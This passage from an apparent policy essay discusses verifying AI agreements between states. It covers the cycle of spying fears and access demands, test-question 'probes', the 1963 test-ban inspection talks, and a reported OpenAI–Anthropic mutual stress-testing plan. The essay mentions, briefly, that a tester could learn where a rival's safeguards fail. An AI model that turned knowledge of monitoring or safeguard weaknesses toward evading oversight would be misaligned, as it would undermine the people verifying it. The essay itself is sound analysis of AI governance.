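### Fear of spying and demands for access

Daley thinks these suspicions can reinforce each other. A state that fears spying gives inspectors less access, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Domestic opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand stronger proof. Stronger proof requires more access, which makes the inspected state more afraid of spying. Better technology may not help, because an AI system that detects more violations can also infer more secrets from the same data.

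In early 1963, during negotiations for a complete ban on nuclear tests, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year on its territory, and the United States wanted seven. Each number reflected how much doubt and spying a government was willing to accept, rather than a calculation of how many inspections would be enough. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that needed inspections.

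Daley writes about declared training runs, so applying his argument to probes is an inference. With probes, the verifier's fear of exposure can start the cycle as well. If the verifier holds back its best questions, the test is weak and a low score satisfies few critics at home. They ask for harder questions, which would expose more. The tested state sees the questions becoming more specialised and suspects that the verifier is collecting intelligence.

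Daley suggests slowing the cycle by agreeing in advance which threats a monitoring system has to detect, and by measuring what the system leaks as well as what it detects. A trusted panel could examine the sensitive details and publish its conclusions with their margins of uncertainty. He also wants joint technical tests before governments settle on their negotiating positions. Scientists did this for nuclear tests, but they took two decades, which he considers far too slow for AI.

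For probes, the two sides could practise with harmless questions on an old open-weight model. They would learn how much the host could infer from its logs, without risking any secrets. The exercise would not show how either side would behave with a valuable model, but it could reveal a leak before it did any harm.

The exchange of testing practices that Washington expects from its new dialogue with Beijing is more modest. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues think procedures and good practice are among the easier things to cooperate on, as long as the two sides keep to what both already know.

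### Nuclear locks and a deal between companies

The United States needed no inspectors or treaty to share basic designs for nuclear locks with the Soviet Union, because it benefited from the Soviets' use of the designs even if it got nothing in return. This fits Coe and Vaynman's reasoning that a state will disclose information on its own if doing so helps it.

With most dangerous probes, the verifier wants the model's response, and the rival's use of the question is usually a drawback. Even when a probe reveals a weakness that both sides want fixed, the model's owner might repair only that weakness and leave similar ones, so the verifier should hold back some questions to check the repair.

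The American companies OpenAI and Anthropic came close to a more direct exchange in 2026, as The Information first reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI*. According to a summary by the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 (*报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*), the companies and their lawyers discussed a legally binding agreement to look for weaknesses and dangers in each other's models. Each would have had access to the other's commercial models through the ordinary programming interface, but not to unreleased ones. Both promised not to retain the other's data from the tests. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) also describes the plan as covering public models.

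It is not known why the companies dropped the plan. *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026), an article for investors, offers some possible explanations. A tester could train its own model on the responses, and it would learn where its competitor's safeguards fail. A company that released a model after a rival's written warning could also face large legal claims. These explanations are guesses, but they all concern risks to the company under test.

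The promise not to keep data would have dealt with part of the verifier's problem, since a company that deletes the questions can't study them later. The two companies could have enforced it in an American court. No court could order China or the United States to open its servers and prove it had deleted a set of probes, and neither would be likely to obey such an order. The plan also left out unreleased models, so even these companies had not agreed to test the systems that would worry a rival government most.

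A shared institution might make such exchanges easier. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies hope to launch a safety standards body by early 2027, without government oversight. Coe and Vaynman agree that a third party could in principle remove the trade-off if both sides trusted it. But China would have little reason to trust a body set up by three American companies.
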